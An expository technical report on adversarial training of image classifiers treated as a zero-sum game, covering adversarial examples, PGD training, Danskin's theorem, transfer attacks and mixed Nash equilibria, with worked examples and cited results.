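# Adversarial training as a game, and how the size of a classifier class affects it

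## What are adversarial examples, classifier classes and zero-sum games?

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to each input. Adversarial training aims to make a classifier harder to fool by fitting it to inputs that an opponent has altered to make it fail, rather than to the original data, as in ordinary training. Researchers often describe this as a game in which one player alters the inputs and the other picks a classifier from a fixed set. The size of that set affects both the outcome of the game and the amount of data needed for training. The vocabulary comes from machine-learning security, statistics and game theory.

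### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that an opponent has altered, within a set limit, so that a classifier labels it wrongly. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the photograph to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then added a faint pattern of noise. A person sees no difference between the two pictures, but the network labelled the second one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. (Both percentages appear in the caption that *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, prints with the images.)

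Goodfellow and colleagues chose the noise by computing, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would make the network's error larger or smaller. They then moved the value by 0.007 in the direction that increased the error. A step of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest change that an 8-bit image file can record, but the steps have a large combined effect because there are so many of them. A linear classifier, for example, multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n input values, the weights have average size m and every value moves by ε in the harmful direction, the sum moves by εmn. With 150,000 input values, an average weight size of 0.01 and steps of 0.007, the sum moves by 10.5. Random noise of the same size has much less effect, because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel.

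The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest distance the adversary may move an input. Its meaning depends on how distance is measured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) contrasts two common choices. The maximum norm, used in the panda attack, limits the change to each coordinate separately, so it permits many tiny changes at once. The Euclidean norm limits the overall length of the change. Both give an exact rule for what the adversary may do, though neither perfectly models what people notice.

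Budgets also differ between data sets. In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) allow 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and only 0.03125 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The larger budget is workable on MNIST because its pixels record little more than ink or no ink, and people can still read a digit after a sizeable change. This matters because the definition of an adversarial example assumes that the original label is still correct after the change.

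Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces them to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found that they could build such attacks effectively using gradients, which measure how the error changes with each input value, and one of the groups coined the term "adversarial example". NIST's definition is narrower than the one above because it requires the classifier to output a label the attacker chose, whereas this report counts any wrong label. NIST lists adversarial training among the most promising defences but notes that it lowers accuracy. It still describes mitigating adversarial examples as an open challenge.

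### Risk, empirical risk and their adversarial versions

A loss function ℓ gives a number for how bad a prediction is. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of a classifier f is its expected loss on an input x and label y from the data distribution D:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

With the 0–1 loss, this is simply the probability of an error. Nobody who trains a classifier knows D, however. What they have is a sample of n labelled examples, and on it they can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the sample:

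$$\hat R(f) = \frac{\ell(f(x_1),y_1)+\dots+\ell(f(x_n),y_n)}{n}$$

The adversarial versions change one thing. Before the loss is taken, the adversary moves each input to the worst point x′ within the budget, where d is the chosen distance:

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

$$\hat R_\varepsilon(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{d(x_i,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y_i)$$

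The first is the adversarial risk and the second is the adversarial empirical risk. The maximum is inside the expectation, so the adversary sees the classifier and picks a separate move for each input. Because it may leave an input unchanged, the adversarial risk is never lower than the ordinary risk, often called the clean risk. The two are equal when the budget is zero.

Training rarely uses the 0–1 loss because its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump from 0 to 1, where it is undefined, so gradient-based methods can't use it to improve the classifier. Training instead uses a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. On the clean panda, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.577, or about 0.55. On the altered panda, the classifier gives "gibbon" a probability of 99.3%,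 so "panda" gets at most 0.7% and the cross-entropy is at least 4.96. The 0–1 loss goes from 0 to 1 on the same pair.

### Classifier classes

A classifier class, written F, is the set of functions that training can choose from. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, call it a hypothesis class and stress that the learner must fix it before seeing the data. A neural network's architecture determines its class, which contains every function that some setting of the weights produces. A member of F with the lowest adversarial empirical risk is called a robust empirical risk minimiser, or RERM. Adversarial training tries to find an RERM and in practice finds an approximation.

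Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use a rule that memorises to show why the choice of classifier should be restricted. The rule outputs the recorded label at every training point and 0 everywhere else, so its empirical risk is zero on any sample. But in their example, where half of all inputs have the label 1, its true risk is 1/2, no better than random guessing. This failure is called overfitting. The adversarial empirical risk reveals it here, because an adversary with any budget above zero can move each training point with label 1 slightly off its recorded position, and the rule then outputs 0. In general, though, a low adversarial empirical risk does not rule out overfitting.

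Classes often come in nested families, where each class contains the one before it and more functions besides. The larger class is then the richer one. Three families are useful to have in mind:

- **Thresholds and intervals on a line.** A threshold outputs 1 to the left of some point a and 0 to the right. An interval rule outputs 1 between two points and 0 outside them. If the left end may lie at minus infinity, every threshold is also an interval rule, so the intervals form the richer class. They still cannot label three points in a row 1, 0, 1.
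- **Polynomials of rising degree.** The classifier outputs the sign of a polynomial in x. A polynomial of degree k crosses zero at most k times, so along a line the label can switch at most k times. Every polynomial of degree up to 3 also belongs to the class of degree up to 5.
- **Networks of rising width.** A layer with 200 units can reproduce anything that a layer with 100 units computes, because training can set the outgoing weights of the extra units to zero.

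Formal measures of capacity, such as the VC dimension, compare such classes by how their functions can label a set of points. Counting the functions does not help, because even the very limited class of thresholds contains infinitely many, one for every position of a.

### Zero-sum games

In mathematics, a game consists of players, the moves available to each player, and a payoff for every combination of moves. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss, so a single number describes the outcome. One player tries to maximize this number and the other tries to minimize it.

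Matching pennies is the standard small example of a zero-sum game. Two players, Even and Odd, each show one side of a coin. Even wins a penny from Odd if the sides match, and Odd wins a penny from Even if they differ. Each cell in the table below gives Even's payoff first.

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

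If Even has to show a coin first, Odd shows the opposite side and Even gets −1 whichever side Even chose. This is the game's max-min, the highest payoff Even can secure when Odd replies knowing Even's move. If Odd has to go first, Even copies Odd's coin and gets +1, which is the min-max. In both terms, the first word refers to the player who moves first. The max-min can never exceed the min-max in a zero-sum game, because a player can't do worse by knowing the opponent's move before choosing. In matching pennies the gap between them is 2, since whoever moves second can always win.

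Randomness closes the gap. A pure strategy is a definite move, such as heads. A mixed strategy is a random choice among moves. Let Even show heads with probability p and Odd with probability q. Even's expected payoff works out as

$$(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

If Even sets p to 1/2, the first factor is zero and Odd's choice of q makes no difference. Likewise, if Odd sets q to 1/2, Even's choice of p makes no difference. A player who goes first now reveals only the probabilities, not how the coin will land, so max-min and min-max are both 0. When the two are equal, their shared value is called the game value.

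A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because whatever the players show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. Its only equilibrium is for both players to show heads or tails with equal probability. If Even showed heads more often than tails, Odd would always show tails, and Even would then want to switch to tails as well.

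In the adversarial setting, the player who picks the classifier wants a low loss and the adversary wants a high one. A mixed strategy for the first player is to draw a classifier at random from a distribution over F, and a mixed strategy for the adversary is to choose at random where to move each input. Unlike Even and Odd, both players usually have infinitely many moves, so the existence of an equilibrium must be proved separately.

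### A data set with three points

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, offer a data set small enough to work through by hand. All inputs lie on a line. Half of the probability mass sits at 0 and has the label −1. A quarter sits at −1 and a quarter at +1, and both of these have the label +1. The adversary's budget is 1. There are two classifiers, given by the signs of

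$$f_1(x) = -x-\tfrac12 \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_2(x) = x-\tfrac12$$

So f₁ outputs +1 only to the left of −1/2, and f₂ only to the right of +1/2. The table shows how f₁ classifies the three points, first on clean data and then after the adversary's move.

| Point | Label | Share of the data | f₁ on the clean point | Adversary's move | f₁ after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1/2 | −1/2, right | to −1 | +1/2, wrong |
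| −1 | +1 | 1/4 | +1/2, right | to 0 | −1/2, wrong |
| +1 | +1 | 1/4 | −3/2, wrong | stays | −3/2, wrong |

On clean data, f₁ misclassifies only the point at +1, so its clean risk is 1/4. After the adversary moves the points, f₁ misclassifies all of them, so its adversarial risk is 1. The classifier f₂ is the mirror image of f₁, so it has the same two risks. Meunier and colleagues use this example to show that choosing randomly between f₁ and f₂ is more robust than using either alone.

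The budget is so large for this data set that the adversary can move an input with label −1 exactly to where inputs with label +1 normally are. A sensible budget for images would rule this out, so the example is a poor model of photographs, but the large budget keeps the arithmetic short.

The size of the class matters to the game because the class is the classifier player's set of moves, so adding classifiers changes the game. With only f₁ and f₂ available, every pure strategy has an adversarial risk of 1. Adding the constant classifier that always outputs −1 lowers the best adversarial risk to 1/2. This classifier is right about the point at 0 and wrong about the other two, wherever the adversary moves them, so its clean and adversarial risks are both 1/2. Adding the sign of x² − 1/2, a polynomial of degree 2, lowers the best clean risk to 0 because it labels all three clean points correctly.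 But the adversary can make it fail on every point, so the best adversarial risk stays at 1/2. No other classifier can lower that risk further, because the adversary can always move both outer points to 0, where the two labels are then equally common and any classifier errs on half of the data.

The adversary's best attack depends on the class too. Bose and colleagues trained classifiers on two interleaved crescents of points. Against linear classifiers, the best attack shifted every point in a crescent by the same amount. Against polynomials of higher degree, it pushed the corners of the two crescents closer together. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean inputs. But if a class is rich enough to contain the memorising rule,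 training can fit a sample without learning anything about new inputs.

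## How is adversarial training written as a game between a generator and a classifier?

The adversarial risk includes the adversary's best reply, so minimising it is a game in which the player choosing the classifier moves first. Mądry and colleagues made this the standard way to state the problem. The underlying idea is to choose the decision whose worst outcome is least bad, which they trace to papers by the statistician Abraham Wald from 1939 onwards.

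### The min-max objective

The objective of Mądry and colleagues is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here θ is all the network's weights, so choosing θ means choosing a member of the classifier class. The change to the input is δ, and S is the set of changes the adversary may make. Under the maximum norm, S contains every δ with all coordinates between −ε and ε. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy. The inner maximization is the attack on a given network, and the outer minimization trains the network to withstand it. Because the maximum is taken over all of S, a low value is a guarantee against every attack that uses changes in S, including attacks not yet invented.

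The formula has a separate maximum for each input, which may not look like one opponent making one move. On a finite sample the two descriptions agree, as a short derivation in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) makes clear. What the adversary does to one input places no limit on what it may do to another, so

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta_i\in S}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)=\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n\in S}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)$$

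The right-hand side describes a single adversary who moves the whole training set at once.

### The linear case

For linear classifiers, the inner maximum has an exact formula. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier output the sign of w·x. The margin is y w·x, which is positive when the classifier predicts the label correctly. The logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), which rises as the margin falls.

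A change δ adds y w·δ to the margin. Each coordinate contributes y wᵢδᵢ to this sum, and the lowest value it can take within the budget is −ε|wᵢ|, at δᵢ = −εy sign(wᵢ). Adding these up, the adversary can lower the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁, and the worst-case loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+\exp(-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big)$$

Suppose w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5), y = +1 and ε = 0.3. The clean margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the loss is about 0.20. The adversary lowers the first coordinate by 0.3 because its weight is positive, and raises the second by 0.3 because its weight is negative. The input becomes (0.7, 0.8), and the margin falls to 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6. The formula gives the same result, since ‖w‖₁ = 3 and 1.5 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.6. The loss rises to about 0.44. The classifier still predicts the right label, and ε would have to be at least 0.5 for the adversary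 to bring the margin down to zero.

With more coordinates the damage is far greater. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate went from 1.6% on clean images to 99% under this attack with a budget of 0.25. (Their printed formula multiplies the penalty by y, which would wrongly lower the loss for examples labelled −1. Bose and colleagues give the form above.)

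The best change depends on the label and the weights but not on x, so the best attack on linear classifiers in the crescent experiment shifted every point of a crescent by the same amount.

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles L1 regularisation, a common penalty on large weights, but that penalty is normally added outside the loss. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) compares the two forms. In the example, if w grows tenfold, the altered margin becomes 6 and the adversarial loss drops to about 0.0025, while a penalty outside the loss would rise to 9. Adversarial training stops penalising the weights once the classifier is confident enough to withstand the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar difference in a nonlinear network on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well with a budget of 0.25, whereas an L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the training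 error above 5%.

### The training loop

Deep networks have no such formula, so training has to search for the worst point. Mądry and colleagues used the following loop.

1. Draw a small batch of labelled examples.
2. Move each input to a random point within its budget.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Move every coordinate by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any coordinate that has gone more than ε from its original value. Repeat a fixed number of times.
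4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered inputs, treating those inputs as fixed. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Start again with a new batch and the new weights.

The third step is projected gradient ascent. Most papers call it PGD, for projected gradient descent, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. In symbols, with Π for the operation that pulls a point back inside the budget,

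$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The attack on the panda photograph was one such step with α equal to ε. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they took 7 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. Each weight update on CIFAR-10 therefore needs eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

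The extra steps are worth taking. When Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against the one-step attack, it correctly classified 95.1% of one-step adversarial inputs but 0.0% of those made with seven steps. A network of the same design trained against the seven-step attack correctly classified 56.1% of the one-step inputs and 50.0% of the seven-step inputs. The first network had adapted to the narrow set of inputs that the one-step attack produces.

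The search may not find the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for several images. The searches ended at points far apart, but with very similar losses and no outliers. This suggests that gradient-based searches will rarely find a point with a much higher loss, though an isolated one could still exist. The search used in training also falls somewhat short, since the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy dropped from 50.0% to 45.8% when the attack took 20 steps rather than 7.

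### Why training uses the gradient at the worst point

Step 4 treats the altered inputs as fixed, which looks like a mistake because the adversary will change its attack as soon as the weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that training on their one-step attack could not account for this reaction. They tried attacks that do, but these regularised the network less well.

Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives conditions under which the reaction can safely be ignored. For a single example, write the worst-case loss as

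$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

The theorem requires S to be compact, which for ordinary inputs means closed and bounded. The loss must be differentiable in θ for every δ, and its gradient must vary continuously with θ and δ. Under these conditions, if there is exactly one worst change δ* at the current weights, φ has a gradient at those weights, and that gradient equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*.

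For any weights θ, φ(θ) is at least L(θ, x + δ*, y), because φ takes the maximum over all changes. The two are equal at the current weights, so their difference reaches its minimum of zero there. The gradient of the difference is zero at that minimum, so the two functions have the same gradient at the current weights.

The linear example confirms this. The gradient of the altered margin, y w·x − ε‖w‖₁, with respect to w is (1, 0.5) − 0.3 × (1, −1) = (0.7, 0.8), which is the altered input.

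Neural networks break the conditions. Common components such as ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, have kinks where no gradient exists, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on one. The search for δ* is also only approximate. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply, although the method tends to work in practice.

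Ties cause a subtler problem. If several changes are equally bad, the theorem gives only the slope of φ in each direction h, where S*(θ) is the set of worst changes:

$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)}h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

Mądry and colleagues inferred that stepping against the gradient at any one worst point must lower the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, illustrate the error with a single weight θ and the loss θδ, where δ lies between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|, and at θ = 0 every δ is equally bad. Picking δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the step decreases θ, but |θ| rises in both directions. Mądry and colleagues had shown that the loss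 rises along the gradient and concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction, which does not follow at a kink.

The same kink appears in the linear case, where ε‖w‖₁ has a corner wherever a weight is zero. Near-ties matter too, because steps have a finite length. From θ = 0.01, a step of 0.1 against the gradient leads to θ = −0.09, and the worst-case loss rises from 0.01 to 0.09. According to Cevher, searches from different starting points typically find several distinct changes with similar losses, so ties are a realistic concern.

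A weaker claim still holds, which *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) states: the method computes a subgradient. At a kink, this is the slope of one of the surfaces that meet there. In convex problems, subgradient steps of shrinking length converge, even though a single step may increase the loss. Latorre and colleagues proposed a different way to choose the step direction, which made robustness on CIFAR-10 rise faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common rescaling layer, and they could not explain why.

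### Do both players want the same loss?

In a zero-sum game, one player tries to minimize a quantity and the other tries to maximize it. The goal of adversarial training is to reduce the error rate, but the training loop uses cross-entropy as the objective for both players. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) object to this in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the 0–1 loss, up to a constant factor. The classifier can safely minimize this bound because the error rate has to stay below it, but an adversary who raises the bound may leave the error rate unchanged.

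Suppose there are three labels and the adversary can make one of two changes. After the first, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each. After the second, it gives the correct label 0.45, one rival 0.50 and the other 0.05. Cross-entropy is about 0.92 for the first and 0.80 for the second, so an adversary who maximises cross-entropy picks the first. The classifier then predicts the correct label, although the second change would have caused an error. This cannot happen with two labels, because lowering the probability of one raises that of the other.

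Robey and colleagues therefore give the players different goals. The classifier still minimises cross-entropy, while the adversary looks for the wrong label whose score it can raise furthest above the correct label's score. In the CIFAR-10 results that Cevher presents, this version avoided robust overfitting, where accuracy on altered test inputs falls as training continues. The objection is valid for practice with many labels, but it applies less to the theory of the game, much of which uses the 0–1 loss directly.

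### Three descriptions of the attacker

So far the adversary has picked a separate worst point for each input. Researchers also describe it in two other ways.

One player, the generator, is a network g. It takes the input x, the label y and a random draw z, and outputs an altered input g(x, y, z) that must lie within ε of x for every z. Because z is random, the generator may alter the same input differently each time. Once trained, it produces attacks without a new search for every input.

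The other considers only the resulting distribution of data. Meunier and colleagues define the set of distributions that the adversary can reach from the original distribution P. A distribution Q belongs to this set if examples from P and Q can be paired so that, with probability one, the labels in each pair match and the inputs are at most ε apart. The adversary can split the examples at a single point, for instance by moving half of them left and half right.

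Against a fixed classifier, moving distributions gives the adversary exactly the same power as choosing a worst point for each input. Meunier and colleagues prove this as

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x'),y)\big]$$

where Q ranges over the reachable distributions. The argument goes both ways. Moving each input to its worst point produces one of the reachable distributions, so the right side is at least as large as the left. And however an adversary spreads an input over its neighbourhood, the average loss there cannot exceed the loss at the worst point, so the right side is no larger. The proof needs a loss that is non-negative and bounded and that does not jump down at the very points where it should reach its maximum. The 0–1 loss qualifies for continuous classifiers if a score of exactly zero counts as an error. Cross-entropy qualifies only if something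 keeps the predicted probabilities away from zero.

The result also holds if the classifier player draws a classifier at random, provided that the adversary knows the probabilities but not which classifier was drawn. A generator matches the other two descriptions only if it can represent a worst-point rule. A network of limited size may do worse than such a rule but can never do better.

### Who moves first

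The equality depends on the adversary moving second. In the min-max problem, the classifier player chooses a classifier first, and the adversary sees it before attacking. In the max-min problem, the adversary first commits to a way of altering the data, and the classifier player then picks the best classifier for the altered data.

Let V(f, g) be the expected loss when the players choose f and g. For any particular pair f₀ and g₀,

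$$\min_{f}V(f,g_0)\;\le\;V(f_0,g_0)\;\le\;\max_{g}V(f_0,g)$$

The first inequality holds because the minimum over all classifiers cannot exceed the value at one of them, and the second for the mirror-image reason. The left end does not depend on f₀ and the right end does not depend on g₀. So g₀ can be the choice that makes the left end as large as possible, and f₀ the choice that makes the right end as small as possible. This gives

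$$\max_{g}\min_{f}V(f,g)\;\le\;\min_{f}\max_{g}V(f,g)$$

This inequality, called weak duality, holds for any loss and classifier class for which these optima exist. Equality requires further assumptions, such as convexity or random choices of classifier.

Weak duality means that any fixed way of altering the data gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every classifier in the class. The bound of 1/2 for the three-point data set came from one such alteration.

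The same data set shows why randomness helps an adversary that moves first. With only f₁ and f₂ available, the risk is 1 if the adversary moves second. If it moves first and must send the point at 0 to a single place, at least one of the two classifiers labels that point correctly, and the risk is 1/2. If it can send half of that point's mass to −1 and half to +1, and it moves both outer points to 0, each classifier errs on 3/4 of the data, so splitting the mass raises the risk from 1/2 to 3/4. An adversary that already knows the classifier gains nothing by splitting mass.

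In a Stackelberg game, one player commits openly and the other replies. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, model attacks this way when the attacker can inspect or query the target, with the defender as leader. They treat transfer attacks, which an attacker prepares on a substitute model, as simultaneous play. They then measure what a defender loses by revealing only whether its model has been hardened against attack. The table shows the target's error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for one of their nine attacks.

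| | Defender uses an ordinary model | Defender uses a hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker prepares on an ordinary model** | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| **Attacker prepares on a hardened model** | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the attacker and defender choose at the same time, the defender does best to use the ordinary model 21.53% of the time, and the expected error rate is 36.07%. If the defender has to announce one model first, it picks the hardened model and the rate is 36.41%. Across nine attacks and two data sets, Fenaux and colleagues found that announcing the choice raised the error rate in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 percentage points. The increase comes from having to commit to one model, which their Stackelberg game requires. A defender who announced only the probabilities would lose nothing, as in matching pennies.

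### Games before deep learning

The first games of this kind came from spam filtering, since spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated the problem as a game between the classifier and the adversary. They derived a classifier that is optimal given the adversary's optimal strategy, and in spam experiments it greatly outperformed a classifier trained in the standard way. Their analysis assumed that the adversary knows the classifier perfectly, which real spammers rarely do.

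In Globerson and Roweis (2006), the adversary instead deletes a limited number of input features at test time, and training minimises the loss under the worst deletion. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) studied Stackelberg games, in which the learner commits to a model and a data generator responds. Their framework is broader than the zero-sum game because the two players' losses need not be exact opposites. It also fits spam better, since a spammer wants people to read the spam and gains nothing when the filter blocks legitimate email.

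### Adversarial Example Games

The objective of Mądry and colleagues suits a defender who expects the attacker to know everything about the classifier. Bose and colleagues turned the order round to study an attacker who knows very little. Their attacker knows a class F that contains the target, such as all networks of one architecture, and has data similar to the target's training data. It can also train a classifier of its own from F. It cannot see the target or send it queries. The game is

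$$\max_{g}\;\min_{f\in F}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\;z}\big[\ell(f(g(x,y,z)),y)\big]$$

The generator g must stay within the budget, and f is the attacker's stand-in for the target. The order of moves guarantees the attacker a minimum expected loss on the target. If the best classifier in F has an expected loss of v on the generator's output, every classifier in F, including the unseen target, has an expected loss of at least v. When F contains only the target, the game reduces to an ordinary attack on a known classifier. A richer class may contain a classifier that does better on the generator's output, which would lower v.

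The guarantee applies to an exact solution, and two networks trained against each other only approximate one. It is also pessimistic from the attacker's side, because the best defender against altered data is a hardened classifier, whereas most real targets have trained on clean data. Bose and colleagues therefore add a second term, the stand-in's loss on clean reference data multiplied by a weight λ:

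$$\max_{g}\;\min_{f\in F}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\;z}\big[\ell(f(g(x,y,z)),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The term pulls the stand-in towards classifiers that do well on ordinary inputs, as the target presumably does. They found that the most effective attacks required a λ above zero, so the pure game, which leaves out this term, is a poor model of a typical target.

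Their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 compared the generator with up to four earlier transfer attacks. In the first experiment, they divided each data set into random parts, trained classifiers of the same architecture on different parts, and used one as the stand-in and the rest as targets. In the second, the stand-in and the targets had different architectures but the same training data. In the third, the targets had undergone adversarial training, either with the method of Mądry and colleagues or with adversarial examples made on several other networks (ensemble training). The first two rows of the table give attack success rates, and the others the targets' error rates.

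| Targets | Generator | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, same architecture, different training data | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| CIFAR-10, same architecture, different training data | 87.0% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-10, four other architectures, VGG-16 stand-in | 85.2–96.1% | 58.8–64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, four other architectures, ResNet-18 stand-in | 80.2–93.8% | 74.0–87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble training | 41.4–52.2% | 28.8–42.2% |
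| CIFAR-10, Mądry training | 21.6% | 17.2% |
| MNIST, Mądry training | 5.9% | 3.1% |

The generator's advantage was large when the stand-in was a VGG-16 network and modest when it was a ResNet-18, so part of the gain depends on how badly the earlier attacks transferred from a given stand-in. The figures for hardened targets are less certain, because Bose and colleagues were able to train only one target per architecture.

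The row for Mądry training on CIFAR-10 also roughly shows how much an attacker gains by seeing the classifier. The target's error rate was 12.9% without an attack, and the generator raised it to 21.6%. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their own CIFAR-10 network with full access and nearly the same budget, the error rate was 54.2%. The comparison is loose because the attacks and test procedures differed, but the gap is in the direction weak duality predicts.

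### How the game differs from a generative adversarial network

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, also trains a generator against a classifier, and the shared vocabulary invites confusion. A GAN's generator G turns random noise z into new samples, such as pictures of faces. Its opponent, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that a sample is real. In the zero-sum version of the game they play

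$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big]$$

The GAN generator succeeds when its samples have the same distribution as the real data, and the discriminator can then do no better than output 1/2. In an adversarial example game, the generator starts from a real input and may change it only within the budget, and it doesn't need to imitate the data. The classifier has to identify the original label, such as "panda", rather than whether the picture is real. Bose and colleagues add that a GAN's generator minimises a divergence between two distributions, while theirs maximises a kind of entropy, a measure of how hard the altered data are to classify with the functions in F.

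Training a GAN also differs from ordinary adversarial training. In the loop of Mądry and colleagues, the inner problem splits into one small search per input, and Danskin's theorem gives at least a partial justification for the weight update. A GAN's inner player is a whole network, and Cevher notes that the same approach does not carry over. The idealised convergence results for GANs let both players change their functions directly. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that these results rely on convexity, which is lost when the players are neural networks that adjust weights. The game of Bose and colleagues is closer in its training to a GAN than to ordinary adversarial training, because both players are networks that learn at the same time. Bose and colleagues leave its convergence as an open question.

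## When does the game have an equilibrium?

Training can only settle at an equilibrium if the game has one. On the three-point data set, with only f₁ and f₂ available and no random choices, the risk was 1 when the classifier player moved first and 1/2 when the adversary did, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. Allowing random choices makes the two risks equal.

### Solving the three-point game

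Let the classifier player use f₁ with probability p and f₂ otherwise. This random choice of classifier is a mixture. As before, the adversary knows p but not which classifier is drawn.

The adversary moves both outer points to 0, where f₁ and f₂ both output −1 and are therefore both wrong. The point at 0 is harder to attack. Moving it to −1 fools only f₁, moving it to +1 fools only f₂, and no position within the budget fools both. The adversary aims at the likelier classifier and succeeds with probability max(p, 1−p). Since half of the data sits at 0 and half at the outer points, the adversarial risk of the mixture is

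$$R(p)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\max(p,\,1-p)$$

This is lowest at p = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The clean risk stays at 1/4.

Now suppose the adversary sends the point at 0 to −1 with probability q and to +1 otherwise. The expected loss is

$$V(p,q)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\big]=\tfrac34+\tfrac14(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

Apart from the two constants, this is the payoff in matching pennies, so p = q = 1/2 is again an equilibrium, and the game value is 3/4.

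### Mixed equilibria for any class

Meunier and colleagues proved that mixtures close the gap in general. Let μ be a mixture over the class F, and let Q be any distribution of altered data that the adversary can reach. Then

$$\inf_{\mu}\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]=\max_{Q}\inf_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The infimum is the lowest value that mixtures can approach, even if none attains it. The loss must meet the conditions given earlier for the equality between moving points and moving distributions. The class must meet only technical conditions, so the theorem covers networks of any fixed architecture with continuous activation functions.

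The proof applies a minimax theorem by Fan, which permits the exchange under three conditions. The payoff must be convex in the minimiser's strategy and concave in the maximiser's. Both sets of strategies must be convex. The maximiser's set must also be compact, and the payoff must not jump down at the limit of a sequence of the maximiser's strategies. The expected loss meets the first condition because it is an average over μ and over Q, and so is linear in each. Both sets are convex because a blend of two mixtures is a mixture, and a blend of two reachable distributions is reachable if the adversary chooses at random which of the two attacks to use on each input. The set of reachable distributions is compact because no input moves further than ε, so probability mass cannot drift off to infinity and a limit of permitted attacks is also permitted.

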